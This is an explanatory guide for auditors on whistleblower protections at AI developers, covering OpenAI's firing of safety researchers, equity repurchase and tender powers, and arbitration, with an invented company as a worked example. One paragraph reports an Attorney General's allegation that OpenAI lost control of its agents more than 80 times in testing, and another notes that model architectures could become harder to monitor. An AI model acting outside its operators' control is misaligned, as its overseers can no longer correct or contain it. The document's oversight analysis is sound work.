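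OpenAI says its investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, the company's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They said OpenAI was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

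The researchers deny that they ever shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says that the company gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason, without telling him what he had done wrong or when.
- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He calls the dismissals pretextual.
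- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what the problem was. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers also said in their letter that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts.

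Neither side has released the policies, messages or authorisation that Balesni describes, so outsiders can't tell whether his permission covered everything he sent, whether the rules named approved channels at the time, or what the further breach of trust was. OpenAI has referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Employers often have good reasons to keep such matters private, so this silence isn't evidence of retaliation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. If the Signal messages are gone, it may be impossible for either the researchers or the company to prove what they contained.

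Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule against unapproved messaging apps and a vague one about what an authorised contact may discuss. According to the researchers' letter, internal policies were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, staff may have had no settled policy to follow.

Whistleblower law probably would not have helped the fired researchers, since SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who withheld judgment on the firings because he didn't know what the researchers had shared. He said he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and that there probably shouldn't be one. Whether staff may make them therefore depends on the company's own rules, which is a strong reason to make those rules precise.

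An auditor can check this at any developer by asking for the rules that applied on a particular day. She needs to know who could authorise contact with an evaluator, what staff could share, which apps and message settings they could use, and what happened to someone who made an honest mistake. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind in a passage of their letter quoted on the blog TheZvi.

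Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is one person's account, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals, because the remaining staff don't know what those reasons were. A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

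### Model weights and trade secrets

A company's security team could reasonably object to the model exemption because it lets staff take confidential information to many recipients, some with much weaker security than an AI developer. An employee working for a competitor could disguise a theft as a safety report, and the secret would be out before anyone decided whether her belief was reasonable.

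Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one compromise, in which selected evaluators get deep access to information the company can't publish, and then share their conclusions.

Careful drafting can remove most of the danger. Ines can report a failed test by giving its result, its date and the names of the managers who saw it. She doesn't need to hand over the weights, so paragraph (f) excludes them with almost no loss of safety. If an agency needs more, it can ask the company.

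Architecture is a harder case. Anthropic withholds it from METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But one person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The three researchers at OpenAI were worried about architecture in particular, because some new designs could make models harder to monitor. A complete ban on disclosing architecture would have stopped anyone from reporting the details of that danger, so paragraph (f) allows disclosure to government agencies.

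Government agencies may also have few other ways to learn about safety problems. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, reports from staff would be especially valuable.

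A developer can also require the recipient to protect the information it receives. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes using a codename for every unreleased model and making a separate, restricted copy of its code for each evaluation. A developer could require precautions like these in its contract with an evaluator, and then let its own staff speak more freely.

Staff also need a rule for everyday work with evaluators, most of which doesn't involve a Safety Report. Northmoor might adopt this one:

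> Staff may answer questions from any evaluator on the Company's list, and may raise concerns without being asked. They may use Company systems or the evaluator's secure channel, but not disappearing messages. They may not share model weights, model architecture, customer data or legal advice. If any of these is relevant to a danger, they may tell the evaluator that they are withholding something. The Head of Safety will answer questions about this rule within two working days. The Company will not dismiss anyone for an honest mistake in applying it.

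Under the rule, Korbak and Balesni would have had a definite answer about Signal and architecture, although they might not have liked it. Letting staff use the evaluator's channel matters because some people won't speak candidly on a system their employer can read. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff for its assessments.

The auditor should record what employees may tell an evaluator separately from what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld information. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is stricter about publishing what staff say. As Zvi reports, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from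 rumours and honest errors, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report if there is no other record of what she describes. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm the account and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

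## Examining company power over employees' equity

Paragraph (e) of the model exemption lets Ines keep the equity she has earned but doesn't guarantee that she can sell it, so she could have $2 million on paper and still lack the cash for a house deposit. Because Northmoor is private, she depends on tender offers that the company schedules and controls. If she finds a buyer herself, she will usually need the company's consent to transfer the units.

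The auditor should set unvested equity aside before examining these powers. Suppose Northmoor granted Ines $3.2 million of units vesting over four years, and she resigns after 30 months. By then 30/48 of the grant, or $2 million, has vested. She loses the other $1.2 million, as everyone who resigns does, whatever they have said about the company. Losing unvested equity is relevant only if Northmoor fires her over a report, because it is then part of what the retaliation cost her. The terms on vested equity can matter from an employee's first weeks. OpenAI stopped making new staff wait a year for their first equity to vest, as Walker (2025) describes in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*.

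### The powers to look for

| Power | What the company can do to a former employee |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Reduce her vested units to zero |
| Repurchase | Make her sell the units back, sometimes at a price it sets |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Leave her out of a sale that other holders can join |
| Separate sale limits | Let her sell less than current staff, or later |
| Transfer consent | Refuse to let her sell to a buyer she has found |
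| Definition of "cause" or "misconduct" | Treat a disclosure as an offence that triggers another power |
| Discretion to interpret the plan | Decide for itself whether a condition applies |

Definitions are easy to overlook because they don't take away equity by themselves. In 2024, TechCrunch reported that SpaceX could ban current and former staff from tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking written policies. If it fired someone "for cause", it could buy back their stock for $0 a share, according to HR Grapevine (2024). Suppose Northmoor had these terms and Ines gave an outside evaluator a test result that company policy barred her from sharing. She would have broken a written policy, and an executive might well call the disclosure dishonest. Northmoor would then decide what happened to her shares, at least until a court or arbitrator overruled it.

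A forced repurchase gives a former employee cash but takes away any later growth, while exclusion leaves her with the growth but no cash. A company with both powers can choose whichever would harm her more. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Someone forced to sell in early 2024, even at a fair price, would have missed nearly all of that rise.

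### OpenAI's powers over units in 2024

The holding-company documents that Altman signed in April 2023 gave OpenAI several of these powers. Vox reported that the documents required a release, let the company cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and let it choose who took part in tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that another clause let OpenAI redeem a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value in cash.

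The clause on redemption at fair market value alarmed former OpenAI staff. With each grant, they had sent the US tax authority a document stating that the units' fair market value was $0, and they asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take the units for nothing. It probably couldn't, because a unit that shares only in future growth can be worth nothing on the day of the grant and become valuable later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Staff still had to guess what the clause meant, so an auditor should check who sets the price, what date it is based on, and whether the holder can challenge it.

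OpenAI also set different terms for different groups of sellers. In at least two tenders, current staff could sell up to $10 million each and former staff up to $2 million, and former staff usually sold months later. People who had joined competitors sold outside the official tender, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. Under the exit papers, anyone taking part also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

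If the price stayed the same, a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five tenders to sell what a current employee could sell in one. OpenAI aimed for about one tender a year, but by June 2024 it had held only three, with almost two years between the first and the second. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Altman's dismissal in November 2023 had put the third in doubt.

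OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. Even if that is true, former staff could still have had to wait longer than current staff and sell less of their equity, and OpenAI decided who was eligible.

Later that month, the company changed its rules in a document that CNBC (2024) also saw:

- Current and former staff would have the same sale limit.
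- Former staff at competitors would join the official tender on the same terms as other former staff.
- OpenAI would not enforce any clause that forced redemption at fair market value, and would revise its documents to match.
- If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, current staff would still come first.

The priority for current staff mattered in December 2024, when SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock but $2 billion was eligible for sale, according to Goldman (2024) in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. Everyone had the same $10 million cap, but only current staff could count on reaching it. OpenAI assured former staff of just $2 million, their old limit. If everyone had tried to sell the maximum, former staff would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall.

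An auditor needn't object to that priority for current staff if a fixed formula applies it to all former staff. A company may reasonably want to reward people who still work there, and a former employee who criticizes the company would be no worse off than anyone else who left.

The June document left unresolved one difference between current and former employees, over rounds in which staff could donate vested equity to charity and receive tax benefits. OpenAI had offered these rounds to current employees and later opened them to former employees with eligible shares, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

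### What the 2025 restructuring changed

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised its ownership, which its chair explained in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The for-profit business is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes conventional equity, in which all stockholders share proportionally in any rise in value. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together hold about 47%, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*.

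These accounts describe who owns the company, not what it may do to an employee's shares. No public document known by December 2026 showed whether the restructuring ended the 2023 agreement or carried its clauses into new ones. An auditor shouldn't assume either, and should ask for the documents that converted the old units into stock, then check the new terms for each of the old powers.

OpenAI hasn't shut former staff as a group out of its later share sales, though the reported totals can't show whether it left out any particular person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, with a cap of $30 million each and a rule that sellers must have held their shares for two years. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain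 uncertain* reports that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026.

More of the terms may become public if OpenAI lists its shares. It has filed a confidential draft registration statement with the SEC, but Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Companies usually attach their main employee equity plans to these statements.

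### Anthropic, xAI and the effect of a listing

A public listing reduces a company's control over employees' equity because staff no longer need a tender offer to find a buyer. Anthropic ran an employee tender in April 2026, according to Smalera (2026) in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. An auditor can now look for repurchase and "cause" clauses in the plans that accompany Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its other filings.

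Staff still can't sell all their shares at once, because lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling for a time after a listing, release Anthropic's shares in stages. Current and former employees are in the same first release group, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the SEC's minimum.

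These rules help prevent insider trading, and they don't depend on what anyone says about Anthropic. But an auditor should ask who approves the plans and who can grant exceptions to the lock-up, since delaying one person's sale would have much the same effect as excluding her from a tender. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Someone ready to sell at the opening price who had to wait until that close would have received 21% less.

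Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as xAI's owner, so SpaceX's terms may matter to xAI's staff. In 2024, a former SpaceX employee said that a tender ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", according to HR Grapevine. The ban became much less important when SpaceX listed in June 2026. SpaceX could also buy back vested shares within six months of someone leaving for any reason, and such a right can continue after a listing if the agreement allows it. The public reports don't establish whether SpaceX kept this right or applied it to xAI's staff.

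### What three missed tenders cost

Suppose Ines leaves Northmoor with her $2 million of vested units. Northmoor holds a tender every year, and she plans to sell everything in the next one. If she criticises the company publicly, it may exclude her from three tenders without cancelling any of her units, then let her sell in the fourth, three years later than planned.

Her loss depends on two more assumptions. She expects the unit price to rise 5% a year. She would want a 15% annual return to keep most of her savings in one company whose units she can't sell, because she could otherwise spread the money across safer investments or pay off her debts.

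After three years, the units should sell for $2 million × 1.05³, or about $2.315 million. She divides that by 1.15³ to find its value to her at the first tender, about $1.522 million. Exclusion would therefore cost her about $478,000.

Ines can't be sure that Northmoor would exclude her. If she thinks there is a 25% chance, speaking has an expected cost of 0.25 × $478,000, or about $119,000. Staying silent costs her no money. The result changes a great deal with the growth she expects:

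| Expected yearly change in price | Cost of exclusion | Expected cost at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | $1,327,000 | $332,000 |
| 0% | $685,000 | $171,000 |
| +5% | $478,000 | $119,000 |
| +15% | None | None |
| +25% | Gain of $568,000 | Gain of $142,000 |

The last row is plausible. Anyone OpenAI had barred from selling in early 2024 would have become much richer by 2026, provided it let them sell then. But Ines has to decide before she knows the price, and she may need the money sooner. Northmoor might also exclude her permanently. If it did, and never listed its shares, she could lose the full $2 million. A 25% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $500,000.

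Northmoor could truthfully announce that it has never cancelled vested equity, but that would not change any of these figures. If it instead set a believable limit on exclusion and persuaded Ines that the chance was only 2%, her expected cost under the original assumptions would fall to about $9,600.

### Testing how the company has used its powers

The auditor should write down who can exercise each power. The plan may name the board, but the board may have passed the decision to a committee, which may leave it to the chief executive or the finance team. She needs the resolution that authorized each delegation. If nobody can produce one, someone may be making decisions about employees' equity without authority.

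The auditor then extracts every cancellation, repurchase and refused transfer from the equity ledger. Exclusions from tender offers are harder to find because an excluded person's units don't move, so the ledger doesn't record the exclusion. She has to compare everyone who held vested units on the day of each tender with the people the company invited, and then compare the invitees' sale limits. She should also collect threats, whether or not the company carried them out. One example is OpenAI's letter warning a former employee that he would miss future tenders.

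The next test compares leavers who had criticised the company or reported a concern with those who hadn't. Suppose Northmoor has 200 former employees with vested units and left 12 of them out of its last tender. It says that it was keeping information from competitors. The auditor checks where all 200 now work:

| | Work for a competitor | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Had criticised Northmoor | 4 of 5 excluded | 2 of 10 excluded |
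| Had not | 6 of 35 excluded | 0 of 150 excluded |

Northmoor's reason can't explain why it excluded two critics who don't work for a competitor, and it doesn't explain why critics fared so much worse among the 40 people who do. If the company had picked ten of those 40 at random to exclude, it would have had only about a 1% chance of picking four or more of the five critics. There could still be an innocent explanation, perhaps that all four critics joined Northmoor's closest rival, so the auditor has to read each file before she alleges retaliation.

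A company that had excluded no one would pass this test even if fear of its powers had kept every potential critic silent. The auditor should therefore judge the wording of each power separately from how the company has used it.

For every decision against an individual holder, the reviewer should look for written reasons and check their date. A memo from before the tender is much better evidence than one from after the holder's lawyer complained. She should also check whether the company had overlooked the same conduct by someone who hadn't criticised the company, and whether the holder had a chance to reply.

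Excluding someone from a tender should require approval from someone independent, such as non-executive directors whom the person hasn't criticised. Executives may also have a financial conflict. If they are selling in the same tender and buyers want only a limited number of units, each exclusion can let them sell more of their own.

### Narrower terms for legitimate purposes

Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over equity repurchases, and that OpenAI would be "far from the only company" to take a hard line. Other lawyers thought OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined competitors might be open to challenge, especially in California.

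OpenAI explained that treatment by telling staff that the law required it to give certain information to every buyer and seller in the same tender, and that past tenders had revealed detailed finances and unannounced deals with Microsoft. This is a good reason to hold a separate sale for competitors' employees, but not to give them a lower limit or a worse price. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) gives the more general reason that start-ups typically want to manage who owns their shares.

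An auditor can suggest terms that meet these needs with less power over individuals:

| Company's reason | Narrower term |
|---|---|
| Securities law restricts sales of unregistered shares | Refuse a transfer only if a specific rule forbids it, and tell the holder which one |
| Competitors could learn secrets from tender documents | Hold a separate sale for their employees, at the same time, price and limit |
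| The company wants to control who owns its shares | Let it match an outside buyer's offer |
| Buyers want fewer units than holders offer | Reduce sales by a formula published in advance |
| A holder committed fraud or stole trade secrets | Recover the company's loss after a court or arbitrator finds against the holder |

Northmoor's lawyers might reply that they can't foresee every problem and need some discretion. They could keep it and add this:

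> The Company will not cancel or repurchase vested units, or restrict their sale, because of a Safety Report or lawful criticism. Before treating one holder worse than others, it will give that holder written reasons and 30 days to reply. Non-executive directors must approve the decision.

Fraud is the hardest case for this clause, because someone who committed fraud could sell all their equity in the next tender while the company waits for a ruling. Northmoor could let the sale go ahead and have an independent agent hold the disputed part of the proceeds. If Northmoor lost, the seller would receive that money with interest and wouldn't have missed the tender.

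## Looking behind arbitration and confidential settlements

If Northmoor left Ines out of a tender offer for criticising the company, she would probably have to challenge the decision in private, because the agreement she accepted when she joined sends every dispute to confidential arbitration. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's ruling. Berg (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* that a former Tesla employee who lost his race discrimination claims in arbitration failed to meet the "high bar" for overturning the ruling.

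### How a retaliation claim stays out of sight

Arbitration hides the most when a company combines it with class waivers and confidential settlements. In a class waiver, an employee promises not to join other employees in a single case. A confidential settlement ends a dispute with a payment, usually in exchange for the employee agreeing to release their claims and stay silent about the dispute.

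Suppose Northmoor dismisses Ines soon after she reports a failed test. She has to arbitrate, so no court file contains her complaint. The class waiver requires two colleagues who lost their jobs in the same way to each bring a separate case. If Northmoor then settles with Ines, the arbitrator won't rule on her claim. Northmoor's lawyers may have authority to pay her without asking the directors, so a board that receives only a list of lawsuits won't learn of the claim. An auditor who asks about "litigation" may get the same list.

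The American Arbitration Association (AAA) closed 3,471 individual employment cases in 2024, according to its *Employment Dispute Resolution 2024* (2025). About 76% settled, and only 11% ended in an award, which is the arbitrator's decision.

NDTV's *Meta Lawsuit Shows That If AI Fires You, Proving It Is The* describes 26 Meta workers who claim that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose people for layoffs, which Meta denies. Their arbitration agreements prevent them from bringing a class action or having a jury trial. Christine Webber, a lawyer who isn't involved in the case, said that an employee who proved such a claim in arbitration would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The same would be true of an employee who proved in arbitration that her company punished people for reporting failed safety tests.

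An employee's win in arbitration doesn't bind the company in other employees' cases either. In *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare*, a district court relied on a few arbitrators' decisions to invalidate the arbitration agreements of hundreds of other workers. A federal appeals court rejected that approach in 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

Companies can also use arbitration to enforce silence. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, sued Meta in June 2026, alleging that it had gone to an arbitrator to stop her from disclosing corporate misconduct (Berg, 2026, *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*).

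### What US law allows

US courts generally enforce arbitration agreements. In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis*, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to do so even when an agreement stops employees from suing together (Congressional Research Service, *An Epic Decision from the Supreme Court*, 2018). The majority accepted that the policy was "surely debatable" (quoted in Hawkins, 2018). Four of the nine justices dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who called the ruling "egregiously wrong" (Courthouse News).

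Congress has made two exceptions that matter here, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, would add another.

| Law | Claims an employee could take to court despite an earlier arbitration agreement | Does it reach a private AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Retaliation for reporting securities violations or certain kinds of fraud | Generally not |
| Ending Forced Arbitration Act | Cases related to sexual harassment or assault | Yes |
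| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Retaliation for reporting an AI violation or security lapse | It would |

A stock listing would change only the Sarbanes-Oxley exception. This exception mainly protects staff of companies that have SEC-registered shares or must file reports with the SEC, and staff of subsidiaries included in those companies' consolidated accounts. While Northmoor is private, Ines probably can't use the exception, even if she reported that the company had deceived its investors. After a listing, she could take a claim based on that report to the Labor Department and then to federal court. She still couldn't use the exception for a report about a dangerous model whose risks Northmoor had fully disclosed.

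Staff at Anthropic gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. Staff at xAI probably gained it through SpaceX's listing in June, provided SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts. OpenAI's confidential draft registration doesn't give its staff this protection.

Other whistleblower claims can go to arbitration even at a listed company. In November 2026, a California state judge sent a former Live Nation executive's case to arbitration, according to Law360's *Live Nation Ex-VP Must Arbitrate $35M Whistleblower Suit*. The judge was worried about the arbitrator's rules on sharing evidence and told the parties they could bring disputes over evidence sharing to him. SB 53 lets covered employees sue but has no exception for arbitration agreements, so their claims could probably end up in arbitration too.

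The harassment exception can also keep other claims in the same case out of arbitration. SpaceX fired employees who had circulated an open letter objecting to sexually explicit posts by its founder. They sued for harassment and retaliation, and SpaceX tried to enforce their arbitration agreements. On 10 November 2026 an appeals court let them keep their whole case in court, according to National Law Review's *Ending Forced Arbitration Act Ruling Keeps Cases in Court*. The vote was 2–1 (Holland 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*).

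A safety researcher could use this exception only if at least one of her claims rested on the harassment dispute. The exception also doesn't cover disputes that arose and claims that accrued before 3 March 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *Ninth Circuit Issues First Decision Interpreting the Ending Forced Arbitration Act* (2026).

Under the U.S. Congress bill, Ines would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, whatever her arbitration agreement required. But the bill preserves only the rights it creates, so Northmoor could still insist on arbitrating her state-law claims. The bill also does not prohibit secret settlements.

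### Which developers require arbitration

OpenAI's agreement for job applicants and its 2024 exit release both required arbitration. The Meta workers' case shows that Meta uses arbitration agreements, and the harassment case shows that SpaceX does, though that doesn't establish what xAI's own staff sign. Google said in 2019 that it would stop requiring employees to arbitrate disputes, so an auditor there should check whether this still holds and whether it covers Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, no known public document showed whether Anthropic or xAI requires arbitration.

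A lawsuit in open court doesn't show whether a developer has arbitration agreements with its staff. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing over his dismissal. He says the company fired him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Kim may never have signed an arbitration agreement, or xAI may have chosen not to use one.

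The auditor should also read the dispute terms in equity documents. Twitter's former marketing chief signed an arbitration agreement and later signed equity awards that named a court for disputes. A judge ruled that the awards prevailed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Can’t Make Ex-Twitter Officer Arbitrate Claims* (2025). For a contractor like Lucia, the auditor also needs the agency's agreement. Proskauer describes a 2026 California decision that a worker hired through a placement agency didn't have to arbitrate against the company she worked for, because that company wasn't a party to the agreement.

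### Matching claims with payments

To find disputes that never reached a court, the auditor compares five kinds of record covering the same period.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration demands | Claims that appear in no court file | Claims that settled before anyone filed |
| Complaints to government agencies | Retaliation complaints that an agency sent to the company | Confidential tips |
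| Legal invoices | Disputes that outside lawyers handled | Disputes that the company's own lawyers handled |
| Settlement payments | Deals with former and current staff | Deals in equity, or payments that the insurer made directly |
| Insurance notices | Claims and threats that the company reported to its insurer | Claims outside the policy |

She gives each dispute a number and looks for it in all five. A payment without an arbitration demand may have followed a lawyer's letter, and an invoice without a payment may mean the dispute is still open. She should ask the insurer for its own claims history, because the company can't remove claims it has reported, although any it never reported will still be missing. Descriptions of legal work on invoices may be privileged, but she usually needs only the matter's name, the dates and the amounts.

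Next, she compares the people in these disputes with those who had raised a concern, formally or informally, and reads every settlement that involves one of them. For each, she needs to know:

- what the person reported, to whom and when;
- what happened to her job or equity afterwards, and who decided it;
- whether the settlement lets her report to agencies, answer investigators and keep any award;
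- whether anyone investigated the safety problem itself;
- whether the board heard about the claim.

The fourth question is easy to forget. A settlement can end the dispute over someone's dismissal while the test she complained about remains undone.

### What arbitration providers publish in California

California law lets an auditor partly check a company's arbitrations without relying on the company. The California Legislature's *Private arbitration companies* (2014) requires arbitration providers to publish a report, at least quarterly, on the "consumer arbitrations" of the previous five years, which include employment cases. The report names the employer and gives the employee's pay band, the dates, the outcome, the amount of the claim and any award. JAMS publishes its report, *Consumer Case Information*, as a spreadsheet.

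The auditor should search these reports for every company in Northmoor's group. She should also check the less obvious counts of the employer's earlier arbitrations and mediations with that provider. (A mediator helps the parties settle but doesn't decide the case.) If the provider lists five Northmoor arbitrations but the latest entry implies a total of seven, the other two may be older than five years. The mediation count can point to disputes that settled before anyone demanded arbitration.

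The law doesn't require providers to publish what the employee alleged or the terms of a settlement. A retaliation claim by a safety researcher therefore looks the same as a claim for an unpaid bonus. A case may also be missing altogether. Waldron, Yundt and colleagues, in *Arbitration Reporting in California*, identified 32 firms that appeared to offer consumer arbitration in the state. Only 11 met the law's requirements on content, and only three of those fully complied. Finding no entry for Northmoor would be weak evidence that it had no arbitrations.

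### No lawsuits and four settlements

In this invented example, Northmoor tells its board that no employee has filed a retaliation lawsuit since January 2023. Its ledger shows four settlement payments, totalling $665,000. Three went to the former employees whose agreements the auditor found at an outside law firm, and one went to a current Northmoor employee.

| Person | Payment | How the claim began | Earlier safety concern |
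|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | $420,000 | Arbitration demand alleging retaliation | Reported a skipped test five weeks before her dismissal |
| Security engineer | $150,000 | Lawyer's letter alleging retaliation | Reported weak protection of model weights two months before his dismissal |
| Salesperson | $60,000 | Agency complaint about unpaid commission | None found |
| Recruiter, still employed | $35,000 | Internal complaint of sexual harassment | None found |

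Northmoor's statement is true because nobody sued, but it would still mislead most directors, since two people alleged retaliation after raising safety concerns. The California data would probably show only the researcher's case, as an employment dispute that settled.

The auditor can't conclude from the payments that Northmoor retaliated. Suppose its lawyers gave the researcher a 15% chance of winning $1 million and expected a hearing to cost the company $300,000. Fighting the claim would cost $450,000 on average, so paying $420,000 would have made sense even though the lawyers thought Northmoor would probably win.

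The files may tell her more. If the engineer's manager had complained in writing about missed deadlines four months before the report, Northmoor's explanation would be more believable. If the researcher had an excellent review a month before she reported the skipped test, and the manager who skipped it also dismissed her, the case for retaliation would be much stronger. The auditor would still need to hear from that manager and check how Northmoor had treated others accused of the same faults. She might write:

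Northmoor correctly reported that it had faced no retaliation lawsuits. It did not tell the board that it had settled two retaliation claims from people who had raised safety concerns. We have not established whether either dismissal was retaliation. The non-executive directors should commission an independent review of both dismissals.

### How employees fare in arbitration

The best-known figures come from the same California reports. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, Alexander Colvin (2011) analysed 3,945 AAA cases that ended between 2003 and 2007, all under agreements that employers had drafted. Arbitrators decided 1,213 cases after a hearing, and employees won 21.4% of those. The median award was $36,500. Both figures were lower than earlier studies had found for court trials. Employees also did worse against employers with several arbitration cases.

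These comparisons are less decisive than they look because different mixes of claims reach arbitrators and trial courts. If companies settle the strong claims, arbitrators mostly see weak ones, and employees will often lose even if the arbitrator is fair. Judges also dismiss many weak claims before trial, which raises employees' success rate at trial. The California reports give researchers little information to correct for these effects. *Saturns and Rickshaws Revisited* uses a more detailed set of AAA cases because the public data leave out important facts. *Fairer, Faster, Better III* (Pham and Donovan, 2022), which the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform funded, supports arbitration.

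### Privacy and concealment

Speed is the strongest argument for arbitration. The AAA's median time to an award in 2024 was 16.6 months, against 31.6 months to a trial in federal court. The cases may differ, but a 15-month difference matters to someone without a salary. Arbitration can also be inexpensive for the employee, since the AAA caps her administrative fees at $350 and makes the employer pay the arbitrator. But OpenAI's 2024 release split the arbitrator's costs equally, so the auditor should check who pays under each agreement.

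These benefits depend on the company's cooperation. In January 2023, Twitter won a ruling that sent workers with arbitration agreements to individual closed hearings. According to Fortune (2023), the workers' lawyer later said the company was refusing to arbitrate once it realised what the cases would cost. Fortune also cites studies finding that workers often give up rather than arbitrate.

Privacy can matter as much to the employee as to the company. Northmoor's recruiter may not want her colleagues to know about the harassment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Someone in her position might want a private hearing, or a public one to clear her name. She would not have had that choice under an agreement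 she had to accept before the dispute.

Defenders of arbitration reply that it needn't conceal anything. King (2021), in *Statement of G. Roger King*, told a House subcommittee that the law already allowed employees to disclose retaliation publicly and complain to agencies, and that many arbitration agreements guaranteed this. OpenAI's agreement for applicants leaves them free to discuss retaliation claims. But that freedom is of little use if a later settlement takes it away, and it doesn't give the board a count of the people who have complained.

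Northmoor could keep most of the benefits by letting employees choose between court and arbitration after a dispute begins. It could also limit the secrecy in its settlements:

> The parties will keep the payment and Employee's personal details private. Nothing in this Agreement restricts a Safety Report. The Company may tell its non-executive directors and independent auditors about any claim that it punished someone for raising a safety concern, using a code in place of Employee's name.

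## Comparing the contracts with what departing staff are told

A settlement that preserves Safety Reports is of little use to a former employee if the person who hands it to her says that she can't talk to anyone. Most people don't read a separation agreement as closely as an auditor does. They rely on the cover letter, their manager and whoever answers their questions, so they may stay silent even if the contract has a good exemption. A contract can also be stricter than the company's practice, as when a company keeps a lifelong ban on criticism in its forms but never enforces it.

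OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous hotline for staff concerns in April 2024. That spring, it was also telling departing staff that they had to sign its exit papers to keep their vested equity.

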